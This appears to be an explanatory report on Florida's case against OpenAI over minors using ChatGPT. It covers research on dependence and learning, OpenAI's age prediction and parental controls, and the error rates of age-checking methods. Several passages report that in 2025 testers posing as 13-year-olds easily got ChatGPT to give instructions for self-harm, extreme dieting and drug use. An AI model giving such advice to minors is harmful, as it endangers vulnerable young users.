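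Florida supports its claim that ChatGPT "damages adolescents' ability to develop normal human relationships" with a warning by the psychologist Anne Maheux, who is concerned that an agreeable chatbot may lead young people to expect friends and partners never to disagree with them. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Florida cites no measurement of this effect. The state's account of "AI addiction" comes from an article on a website about addiction.

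The best recent evidence on minors and general chatbots is the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media. Among children who used AI, 20% said they would find it somewhat or very hard to go without it for a month, as did 42% of daily users. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of those, or about 9% of all the children who used AI, sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did.

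About 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that relying on AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right. Both could be true, in which case children who are already lonely might be most at risk. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes a chatbot style built around a relationship with the user as especially appealing to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

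In a survey by the research organisation RAND, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Most of those who had sought advice this way had told nobody. The survey covered Character.AI and other products as well as ChatGPT, and some respondents were adults.

Some teenagers who confide in chatbots may be getting useful help. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pools results from earlier studies of adolescents and young adults, reports small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. But those studies tested chatbots as health programmes, some delivered through their own apps, so the results don't directly apply to teenagers confiding in ChatGPT. Researchers at Arizona State University wrote that chatbots' immediate, nonjudgmental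 guidance could benefit teenagers' emotional development but could also disturb how they learn to handle relationships, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

### Thinking and learning

Florida also claims that ChatGPT weakens users' minds, mainly citing an experiment on essay writing. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups. One wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote three essays over several months while a cap of electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity (EEG). Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which people from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and people from the no-tools group used ChatGPT.

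The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning the least coordinated activity between brain regions. They also had trouble quoting from their own essays. When they later wrote without help, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start.

The participants were all adults. They were students aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston, and they had 20 minutes per essay, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* The ChatGPT group used GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned each participant a tool, the experiment provides some evidence of how ChatGPT affects people during such a task, but it can't show what years of use would do. Kosmyna told the magazine that the study had not shown "dumbness in the brain" and couldn't answer whether habitual use changes how people think.

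Florida says that "brain activity was almost halved" and that 83% of AI users couldn't remember a passage they had just written. The first claim is based on a misunderstanding of the measurement. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues explain in their 2026 comment on the essay study that the researchers counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections doesn't necessarily have less active brains. Kosmyna has also said that more connectivity isn't always better, since it can be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload.

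If the 83% refers to the 18 people in the ChatGPT group, it represents 15 people. Participants had to quote from their essays, and a person can forget the wording of a sentence without forgetting the argument. The search engine group quoted about as well as the group without tools, which Stanković and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that relying on outside help does mental harm that builds up over time. They also calculate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as this one had. They see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT made people perform worse.

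Most of the other research in this part of the complaint isn't about minors either. One study surveyed office workers and similar professionals about their own thinking, and another tested doctors making diagnoses. A third found that students who researched a scientific question with ChatGPT reasoned less well than those who used search engines. This is closer to how teenagers use ChatGPT, but Florida doesn't say how old the students were. The state also cites an article, described in its title as "a reflection", which proposes that chatbots may create a kind of mental reliance.

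A January 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, is the only source Florida cites here that is mainly about children. According to Florida, the report draws on interviews with students and on earlier research, and warns of a cycle of dependence that leads to a mental decline more often associated with ageing. The report also cites findings that easy access to ChatGPT lowered students' academic performance, encouraged procrastination and was linked to memory loss.

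Florida doesn't say who took part in the studies behind those findings. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for people who worry that they leave too much thinking to AI, mentions a 2024 study in which university students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge. If Brookings had this research in mind, adult students reported the "memory loss" themselves. Without memory tests before and after, it would be hard to tell whether ChatGPT weakened their memory or struggling students used it more.

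Better evidence for the state's worry comes from a large study the state doesn't cite. According to *PAUSE*, researchers examined 3.2 million exchanges with an automated tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. This record of behaviour is far more persuasive than people's opinions of their own memory, but *PAUSE* doesn't give the students' ages, and other changes in the same years may have contributed.

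The 2026 Common Sense Media survey suggests that a minority of children depend on AI for schoolwork. Among those who used it for homework, 16% said they had difficulty starting or finishing without it, as did 28% of those who used it for homework daily. Of the children who found it hard to concentrate on assignments, 56% used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 45% of other children. AI may be making it harder for them to work alone, or they may be using it because they already found the work hard.

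The effects probably depend a lot on how a teenager uses the chatbot. Teenagers can use ChatGPT to get answers or to prompt them to ask reflective questions. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, told Scientific American that chatbots work best as tutors when they do the second.

### What the research supports for minors

The table compares the main studies Florida cites on age, product and cause.

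| Study | Ages | Product | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Invented users of 13 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Shows what ChatGPT wrote, not its effect |
| Clark | Invented users of 14 to 16 | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT | Shows what chatbots wrote, not their effect |
| Florida Atlantic University | 13 to 17 | Conversational chatbots | No |
| Robb and Mann | 13 to 17 | AI companions, including ChatGPT used as one | No |
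| Namvarpour and colleagues | 13 to 17, by their own account | Character.AI | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Mean of 39.9 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Not for time spent chatting |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 18 to 39 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Only for the essay task |
| Brookings report | Mainly schoolchildren | AI in education | No |

Dangerous advice is the only one of the three harms that researchers have demonstrated using ChatGPT accounts registered to minors. There is good evidence that in 2025 a 13-year-old could easily get instructions for self-harm, extreme dieting and drug use from ChatGPT. The evidence is much weaker on how often real teenagers receive such advice and whether current models would still give it.

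The research partly supports Florida's claim about dependence. A sizeable minority of children say they would find it hard to give up AI, and ChatGPT is the AI they use most. But Florida's evidence of addiction concerns Character.AI, and its evidence that heavy ChatGPT users are lonelier comes from people whose average age was nearly 40. None of the research it cites shows that ChatGPT made teenagers lonelier or drew them away from their friends.

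Students who let ChatGPT do their work probably learn less from that work, so a modest version of Florida's claim about learning is plausible. Its stronger claim, that ChatGPT causes the brain itself to decline, has no good evidence behind it in adults and no evidence in minors.

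## What OpenAI already does about young users

OpenAI allows teenagers on ChatGPT but tries to give them a more restricted version than adults. It expanded that version on 18 August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens. Axios predicted in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the launch would probably revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. Uthmeier filed Florida's motion six weeks later. Walker and Lotz reported that he said "Stop selling it to kids" in a video that day.

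### Terms, registration and logged-out use

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, a user must be at least 13, or older in countries with a higher minimum age. Anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. New users must register with accurate information, and OpenAI may close the account of anyone who breaks the terms.

OpenAI relies heavily on what users tell it. Someone who registers as a 15-year-old goes straight into the teenage version. Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools, says in its guide to ChatGPT that under-13s can't register but that the service appears to lack rigorous age verification. OpenAI's help pages describe no step at which the company asks a parent to confirm permission, so a 15-year-old can break the permission rule by signing up without telling a parent.

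People can use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI introduced logged-out use in April 2024 and said it would block a wider range of prompts and answers for people who hadn't signed in, as Willison noted in *Start using ChatGPT instantly*. In July 2026 a visitor could still open the site and start typing, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*. Logged-out visitors can have only one conversation at a time and can't save it.

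That page doesn't mention age. By default, OpenAI trains its models on logged-out conversations, so a ten-year-old could supply training data without an account, a date of birth or a parent's knowledge. This is close to what Florida alleges about data from children under 13. An order that covered only accounts would not prevent it.

### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

OpenAI's main defence against false birth dates is age prediction, which estimates a user's age from account details and behaviour. The company described its plans on 16 September 2025, three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when those principles conflict.

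The rollout on consumer plans began on 20 January 2026, more than four months before Florida filed its complaint, and the European Union was to follow some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers:

- the age the user has stated;
- how long the account has existed;
- the times of day when the user is usually active;
- patterns of use over time.

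OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about as a signal. A user who claims to be 25 but spends every weekday afternoon on ninth-grade algebra might therefore get the teenage version. OpenAI doesn't explain how much each signal counts or what level of confidence the system requires before treating someone as an adult.

OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. A new account has almost no history, so under a strict reading of that policy, every new user would start in the teenage version until the system had more data. OpenAI doesn't say that it does this. If it trusts the stated birth date at first, a 14-year-old who registers as an adult could use the adult version until the system identifies them as a minor.

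The age estimate can also change, moving an account from the adult version to the teenage one after months of use. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. The account stays active, and most users can ignore the prompt if they don't mind the restrictions. Some accounts may receive a separate notice that requires verification, sometimes by a deadline, but OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page who gets one.

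OpenAI describes only one dividing line in its age estimates, at 18. If a ten-year-old registers with a false birth date and the system estimates that the user is under 18, the child apparently keeps the account and gets the teenage version, even though the terms bar anyone under 13. This could help OpenAI under COPPA, because an estimate that a user is under 18 doesn't amount to knowledge that the user is under 13. But Florida could ask why a company that can estimate whether someone is under 18 has not tried to do the same for 13.

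### Correcting a mistake

An adult in the teenage version can leave it by verifying their age through Persona, a separate company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If the user provides a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

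In January OpenAI promised that adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. According to its current help page, however, users can verify at any time if an updated age prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but for others the option depends on the account, and a fault in the mobile apps shows it to some people who can't use it.

Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so adults aren't asked again. But a teenager who persuades an older brother to take the verification selfie could go undetected, because the system would no longer check the account for signs that the user is a minor.

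OpenAI also has a procedure for minors whose accounts move to the adult version too early. They can select "I'm under 18" and start an age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A cautious teenager might do that, but one who wanted fewer restrictions would have good reason not to.

### How often the system gets ages wrong

OpenAI gives no error rate in its January announcement or on its current help page, where it says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on the company's internal discussions. The system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At that rate, roughly 12 million of the about 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week would get the adult version.

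The 12% figure emerged because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January, arguing among other things that minors would find ways in. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in early March. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* also gives the figure and says that people inside the company had warned about the system's mistakes.

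The system may have improved since then. The number also doesn't measure how often adults are mistaken for minors, and OpenAI could reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* that some adults complained of being put in the teenage version and having to give up privacy to leave it. These complaints confirm that the problem exists, but they don't establish how many adults it affects.

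Neither the leaked figure nor the complaints come from an independent test. A useful test would have researchers register as adults, behave like 14-year-olds and record how long the system took to identify them as minors. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's researchers registered their invented users as 13-year-olds, so their test didn't measure how quickly the system detects minors who register as adults.

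In August 2026, OpenAI said it had added its own evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes on its models. The evaluations cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content, and age-restricted goods and services. They measure how well a model follows the rules for teenagers, but the system doesn't apply those rules to a 15-year-old it mistakes for an adult.

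### What the teenage version changes

In January the restrictions were mainly on content. ChatGPT was to show minors less graphic violence, fewer depictions of self-harm, and less material promoting dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting or body shaming. It was also to avoid sexual, romantic and violent role play.

Since the August launch, ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks, identifies itself as AI, and warns them before they upload sensitive images, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules for its models, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

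For minors, these rules partly meet the motion's requests about human-like habits and prolonged conversations, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention giving up first-person language.

Several new features concern schoolwork. Study mode guides a student with questions and hints, and a reminder can suggest it when someone seems to want a finished assignment. This is a sensible response to the worry that students learn less when ChatGPT does their work, provided students accept the suggestion. OpenAI reports "promising gains" from its early evaluation of such tools but gives no figures in the announcement. It quotes Racquel Gibson, a high school maths teacher in Miami, who says the tools can help students with nobody at home to ask. OpenAI chose the quotation, but her students would lose the tools under Florida's order.

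Teenagers otherwise get what OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* calls "the same capable ChatGPT" on both free and paid personal plans. They see no advertisements. Memory, one of the features Florida objects to, is on by default for teenagers with linked accounts wherever it is available.

### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company consulted Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among others. Robbie Torney of Common Sense called the controls "a good starting point" but said they were only one part of keeping teenagers safe online.

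To link accounts, a parent or teenager sends an invitation by email or phone, and the other accepts it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. At first, families got the extra content restrictions by linking accounts. OpenAI now applies them automatically to teenagers it identifies as minors, and linking lets a parent choose settings and receive alerts.

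OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists what a parent can set. The main options are:

| Setting | What a parent can do | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Remove one layer of restrictions | Restrictions on |
| Training | Keep the teenager's conversations out of model training | Conversations used |
| Memory | Stop ChatGPT from using saved memories | On where available |
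| Voice and images | Switch off either feature | Both on |
| Health | Stop ChatGPT from connecting to health data | On where available |
| Quiet hours | Block ChatGPT at chosen times | No hours set |
| Study hours | Start most new chats in study mode at chosen times | No hours set |

Apart from the content restrictions, the defaults are permissive. If a parent links accounts and changes no settings, the parent receives alerts, but the teenager has no time limit and OpenAI may train its models on what the teenager writes.

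The alerts cover only serious concerns. When OpenAI's systems detect a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. In August 2026 OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders, which staff also review first. OpenAI may also tell a parent that it has permanently closed the teenager's account over violent conversations. By the end of November the company was gradually introducing alerts for temporary suspensions and for violent conversations that ChatGPT had ended. These two alerts don't cover voice mode.

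An alert describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it doesn't include the conversation. Parents can't read chats, see a history or watch activity as it happens, and OpenAI's support staff won't give them transcripts. One argument for this privacy is that a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop asking for help. But a parent who receives an alert has to find out from the teenager what happened.

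Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent gets a notice and then no further alerts. If this system had existed in April 2025, it could have alerted Adam Raine's parents only if he had agreed to link his account and kept it linked.

### Florida's claims in June and now

Florida opened its complaint with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, as Florida Phoenix reported in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The state replied, "Not so." Later in the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office made several specific claims about how little OpenAI did to protect minors. Some were accurate, but the broadest was already out of date when the state filed the complaint.

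| Florida's claim | On 1 June 2026 | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The free version has no age check at all | Wrong for accounts, because the rollout of age prediction had begun in January; apparently right for logged-out use | No sign of change |
| OpenAI can't verify users' ages | Overstated, because adults could verify theirs, but nobody had to prove their age to start | Much the same, though some accounts may have to verify |
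| OpenAI requires no parental consent | Wrong on paper, because the terms required permission; apparently right in practice | No sign of change |
| Parents don't have to link accounts | Right | Right |
| Parents get alerts only through linked accounts, and only in limited situations | Right | Right, but OpenAI has added more situations |
| Parents can't see what a child has told ChatGPT | Right | Right |

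Florida claimed that the free version of ChatGPT had no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", and it didn't mention age prediction when it made that claim. It could fairly have said that a child could use the free version without proving their age. OpenAI can use the omission of age prediction to argue that Florida misunderstood the product it wants to restrict. Florida can answer that age prediction was a weak barrier, because it missed about one minor in eight and logged-out visitors could apparently avoid it altogether.

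Uthmeier made a similar claim on X the day he sued, writing that "the child, not the parent, has control" over whether any protections are in place, according to NE Herald's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman, claims ChatGPT put children at risk*. This is largely true of the parental controls, which a teenager can decline or leave. But OpenAI was already applying content restrictions automatically to anyone it identified as a minor, so the claim was untrue of those, although a child could still try to avoid them by lying about their age.

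He also said that OpenAI should pay and change the program "to ensure there are parental controls", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. ChatGPT had already had parental controls for eight months. If he meant compulsory ones, OpenAI could meet much of that demand without excluding anyone by requiring every teenager to link their account to a parent's.

OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". That is a reasonable description of what happens when a teenager gives a true birth date, but a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets the adult version by default. OpenAI acknowledged when it launched parental controls that its safeguards were "not foolproof", but a parent who saw only the advertisement wouldn't know that.

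The September motion relies partly on older evidence. According to Walker and Lotz, it quotes a researcher's reaction to testing ChatGPT: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The researcher heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which ran the test before OpenAI introduced parental controls, age prediction or ChatGPT for Teens. His remark is a poor guide to what a 14-year-old whose account is correctly identified as a minor's would encounter now.

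Florida's other charge, that OpenAI lacks adequate measures to keep minors out, is harder to dismiss. It is true almost by definition for teenagers aged 13 to 17, because OpenAI invites them to use ChatGPT and designs features for them. The charge is more serious for children under 13, because OpenAI's terms exclude them but they can still get in by giving a false date of birth.

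## Ways of checking age and their errors

No current method can reliably identify which ChatGPT users are minors without asking many adults to give up some privacy. Software that estimates age from a face is least reliable for people close to 18. Document checks are good at establishing a date of birth, but they exclude adults who have no suitable document or won't share one. The most workable design is probably to estimate everyone's age, then ask for a document from anyone the estimate can't confirm is an adult.

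Florida accused OpenAI in June of lacking adequate "age verification". *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a review of 85 publications, concludes that this phrase doesn't describe a single mechanism. The broader term, age assurance, covers any way of finding out whether a user is old enough, by proof or by estimate. An order that demanded "age verification" without defining it would invite a dispute over whether an estimate is enough.

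### The main methods

| Method | What the user provides | Who sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | A date | OpenAI | Anyone can lie |
| Age prediction | Nothing new | OpenAI | Some adults and minors behave alike |
| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | A checking company, or only the user's device | Large errors near 18 |
| Document and selfie | An identity document and a live selfie | A checking company | Some adults have no document |
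| Bank or mobile records | Permission to consult a record | The bank or operator, and often a go-between | The record may describe a parent |
| App store or device signal | Permission to share an age range | The platform, then OpenAI | The account may have the wrong age |

Asking users for their birth date is the cheapest check and collects the least personal information, but it would become less reliable under Florida's order. A 15-year-old who gives a true date now gets the teenage version of ChatGPT. Under a ban, that user would lose access altogether, so more teenagers would have a reason to lie.

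Age prediction, which OpenAI already uses, requires nothing extra from the user, but it can misjudge people whose habits are unusual for their age. It may mistake a teacher preparing lessons for a pupil, or a 16-year-old who writes software late at night for an adult. According to the leaked figure, OpenAI's system failed to identify about 12% of minors.

Face estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The model estimates a person's age from a new photograph, and the service compares the estimate with a cut-off. Unlike face recognition, this doesn't require identifying the person. Some products estimate age from a voice or hand movements instead, but these methods are less developed.

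A document check compares the photograph on a passport or driving licence with a live selfie. The document gives an exact date of birth, so the check can identify even someone who turns 18 tomorrow as a minor. It can still fail if the photograph is blurred, the document is forged, or a boy uses the licence of an older brother who looks like him.

A bank or mobile operator can confirm that a customer is an adult without asking for a document again. The user typically logs in to the bank or gives a phone number, and the service receives a yes or no. This check can fail because the record describes the account holder, who may not be the user. If a mother pays for the family's phones, her 14-year-old's number may appear to belong to an adult. Adults without a bank account, or with a prepaid phone, may have no useful record.

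App stores and devices can give apps the age already recorded for a user. Apple's Declared Age Range, for example, lets an app ask for an age range instead of a birth date. This works well if a parent set up the child's account correctly, but badly if the child made the account or uses a parent's tablet. Someone who opens ChatGPT in a web browser may send no age signal.

### How well software estimates age from a face

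The most detailed independent figures come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation software on about eleven million official photographs. Their August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 years on photographs taken for immigration applications.

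An age estimate that is two years too high can let a 17-year-old pass as an adult, but it makes no difference for a 40-year-old. Services that must exclude minors therefore often set the cut-off well above 18, commonly at 25, and ask anyone with a lower estimated age for further proof.

Even with that margin, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% to 52.2%, depending on the algorithm. The table shows the best and worst algorithms on that measure, and a recent one from Yoti, a British company, that falls between them. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

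| Algorithm | 17-year-olds admitted, cut-off 25 | 17-year-olds admitted, cut-off 28 | Adults asked for more proof, cut-off 25 | Adults asked for more proof, cut-off 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Raising Yoti's cut-off from 25 to 28 reduced the number of 17-year-olds admitted by about 70%, but sent about two thirds more adults to a second check. Part of the difference between algorithms reflects the same trade-off. Software that tends to overestimate ages admits more people of every age, so it sends fewer adults to a second check but lets in more minors.

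Young adults would need a second check much more often than the average adult. With a cut-off of 25, Idemia's algorithm admitted only 10.2% of 20-year-olds and Yoti's admitted 24.2%, and the rest would have needed another check. ChatGPT's adult users are probably younger than NIST's sample, which was spread evenly across ages, so a larger share of them would have to prove their age.

The photographs were also better than many selfies. NIST says that officials took the application pictures during interviews, against a plain background and without glasses. The average error of Yoti's algorithm for people aged 18 to 24 rose from 3.3 years on those pictures to 4.3 on webcam pictures from border crossings. Hanaoka and colleagues didn't test disguises or make-up.

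NIST also tested a one-minute video of a member of its team. The age estimates changed from frame to frame even while he sat almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. A 17-year-old who fails the first attempt might therefore pass a later one, so a service that allows unlimited retries will probably admit more minors than NIST's single-photograph figures suggest.

The technology is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 an algorithm from the German company Dermalog let 1.7% (±1 percentage point) of underage people pass a cut-off of 25, the lowest rate yet. The article doesn't specify their ages, so this figure may not be comparable with the 1.9% for 17-year-olds.

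Australia's government funded a different kind of test, a trial of products on sale or close to it. Its press release, *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, says the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and found age assurance "practical and achievable". The detailed results are less encouraging about using face estimation to enforce an exact age cutoff.

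The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) draws mainly on tests in schools. When age-checking systems had to decide whether someone was at least 16, they wrongly admitted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds, 38% of 13-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13. These figures cover six providers, because the organisers excluded two that did worse. The same systems turned away 13.9% of 16-year-olds according to the trial's table, although its text gives 8.5%.

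A limit of 13 was no easier to apply. Seven providers' face-estimation systems admitted 63% of 12-year-olds and rejected 24% of 13-year-olds. These errors matter for Florida's narrower request about data from under-13s, because few 12-year-olds carry proof of age and a face estimate may be the obvious alternative.

For a limit of 18, the trial's headline figure is that most systems correctly accepted at least 92% of adults when the cut-off was set at 19. That figure doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds were also accepted. The Age Check Certification Scheme itself warns that people who expect the software to enforce an exact age misunderstand what it can do. It gives the example of a service that admits people who appear to be 21 or over, refuses those who appear to be under 15, and sends everyone in between to another check. Most high-school and college students would need that other check.

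Persona, the company OpenAI uses to correct mistaken age predictions, took part in the trial. Its average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across different groups of people. These averages don't show how many 17-year-olds Persona would mistake for adults, which a court would need to know.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial's organisers appointed its only peer reviewer, and notes that some of the trial's advisers resigned in protest. The Age Check Certification Scheme also earns money by certifying age checks, so it has an interest in the industry's success. These are good reasons to distrust the trial's upbeat summary, but weaker reasons to distrust its error tables, which make the products look worse than the summary does.

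*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), which compares the main methods, rates the assurance from age estimation as low to medium and says that accuracy tends to be poorest for teenagers and young adults. NIST's best algorithms deserve a somewhat better rating when the cut-off is 25 or more, but they reach that level by referring nearly all young adults to another method. On their own, they could not enforce a limit of 18 without shutting out most college students.

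### Differences between groups

In NIST's results, face estimation is generally less accurate for women than for men. Accuracy also varies with the region where people were born, which NIST uses as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Hanaoka (2025) reports in *FATE* that the average error ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa.

The gaps are wider among 17-year-olds. Yoti's latest algorithm in the August 2025 update judged 11% of girls born in East Africa and 12% of those born in East Asia to be at least 25, compared with 1.2% and 2% of boys from the same regions. If OpenAI used such an algorithm to comply with Florida's order, it would keep out boys more effectively than girls.

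Among adults, the software can wrongly challenge men more often than women. Biometric Update reports that the algorithm Entrust submitted in 2026 wrongly challenged 12.8% of men and 6% of women, which were among the lowest rates NIST had recorded. Software that overestimates the ages of women and girls will tend to admit more girls and wrongly challenge fewer women.

The choice of product matters as much as the method. One algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology passed 76% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. The company's next version cut the East African figure to 12% but still passed slightly more than a third of boys born in East Asia. An order could reduce this problem by requiring OpenAI to publish error rates for each group rather than a single average.

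Florida has a particular reason to ask for such figures, because NIST's regional comparison includes no region in Latin America or the Caribbean, where many Floridians or their families come from. The comparison covers East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South and South East Asia. NIST also tests photographs from Mexico, but Florida can't assume the results apply to people from Cuba, Haiti or Colombia.

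The Australian trial measured skin tone directly and found an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. The organisers considered this acceptable because no group's error was far enough from the average to break a common rule of thumb for fairness. But an average error doesn't show whether the software guessed too high or too low, and elsewhere the Age Check Certification Scheme reports that the systems wrongly admitted more people with darker skin. It also says its samples of First Nations people were too small to rule out a problem.

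### A worked example

Small error rates can affect a lot of people when a service has millions of users. Suppose that ChatGPT has 3,000,000 users in Florida, that 10% of them are minors, and that OpenAI's system catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors. The 90% is close to what the leaked figure implies for OpenAI's age prediction, but OpenAI has published nothing to compare with the 5%.

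In a group of 300,000 minors and 2,700,000 adults, the system would flag 270,000 minors and miss 30,000. It would also flag 135,000 adults, who would make up one in three of the 405,000 people flagged.

A false positive is an adult wrongly treated as a minor, and a false negative is a minor wrongly treated as an adult. NIST and the Australian trial use these terms the other way round, because they count admission as the positive result. In the example, the system is more accurate with adults than with minors, but false positives still outnumber false negatives by more than four to one because there are nine adults for every minor. If only 5% of users were minors, slightly more than half of the people flagged would be adults.

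OpenAI could require the system to be more confident before treating a user as an adult. If this stricter setting caught 97% of minors but flagged 15% of adults, it would miss 9,000 minors instead of 30,000, but it would flag 405,000 adults instead of 135,000. For each additional minor it caught, it would flag about 13 more adults.

Adding a document check as a second step changes the result. The table compares the possible designs, assuming that 80% of adults who have to show a document do so successfully (the rest have none, refuse or give up) and that 2% of minors get through the document check, for example with a relative's licence.

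| Design | Minors missed | Adults shut out | Adults asked for a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, no second check | 30,000 | 135,000 | 0 |
| Stricter setting, no second check | 9,000 | 405,000 | 0 |
| Original setting, then a document | 35,400 | 27,000 | 135,000 |
| Stricter setting, then a document | 14,820 | 81,000 | 405,000 |
| A document from everyone | 6,000 | 540,000 | 2,700,000 |

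A document check restores access for most of the adults who were wrongly flagged. It can't find the minors whom the first check missed, because OpenAI never asks them for a document, and it lets a few of the flagged minors back in. The stricter setting followed by a document check misses about half as many minors as the original setting alone and shuts out fewer adults, but 405,000 adults have to decide whether to hand over a document.

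Asking everyone for a document would stop the most minors. It would stop 8,820 more than the stricter two-step design, but it would also shut out 459,000 more adults, or about 52 for each extra minor. On these assumptions, it would be hard to defend unless the harm to each minor were very large or nearly all adults could complete the check easily.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 80% of flagged adults would complete the check. If only half did, the original setting followed by a document check would shut out 67,500 adults instead of 27,000. OpenAI should already know what share of the adults it asks to verify their age do so, and a court could order it to disclose that figure before choosing a method.

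### What people give up to prove their age

Age checks collect different amounts of data, and some of it, such as a face or date of birth, can't be changed after a leak. The risk is greater for a chatbot than for a wine shop, because many users tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and fears. A record linking a passport to those conversations would be far more sensitive than either alone.

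OpenAI reduces that risk by leaving the images with Persona, which keeps them for up to seven days. Many companies in the Australian trial went further. Most deleted face images straight after the estimate, and two could process them entirely on the user's device. The companies typically kept only a transaction code that didn't identify the user.

The trial's preliminary findings included "concerning evidence" that some providers were seeking too much personal information, according to Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* disputes the industry's claim that face estimation is privacy-friendly, because people must send the checking company highly sensitive biometric data that it didn't have before. That objection is strong when the photograph goes to a company's server, but much weaker when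 someone independent has confirmed that the photograph never leaves the phone.

Estimating age more accurately can also require storing more personal data. When NIST gave algorithms an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age, the average error of one Idemia algorithm fell from 3.0 years to 2.0. To use this method, OpenAI or its contractor would need access to an old, dated picture of each user, a kind of record that privacy rules usually discourage keeping.

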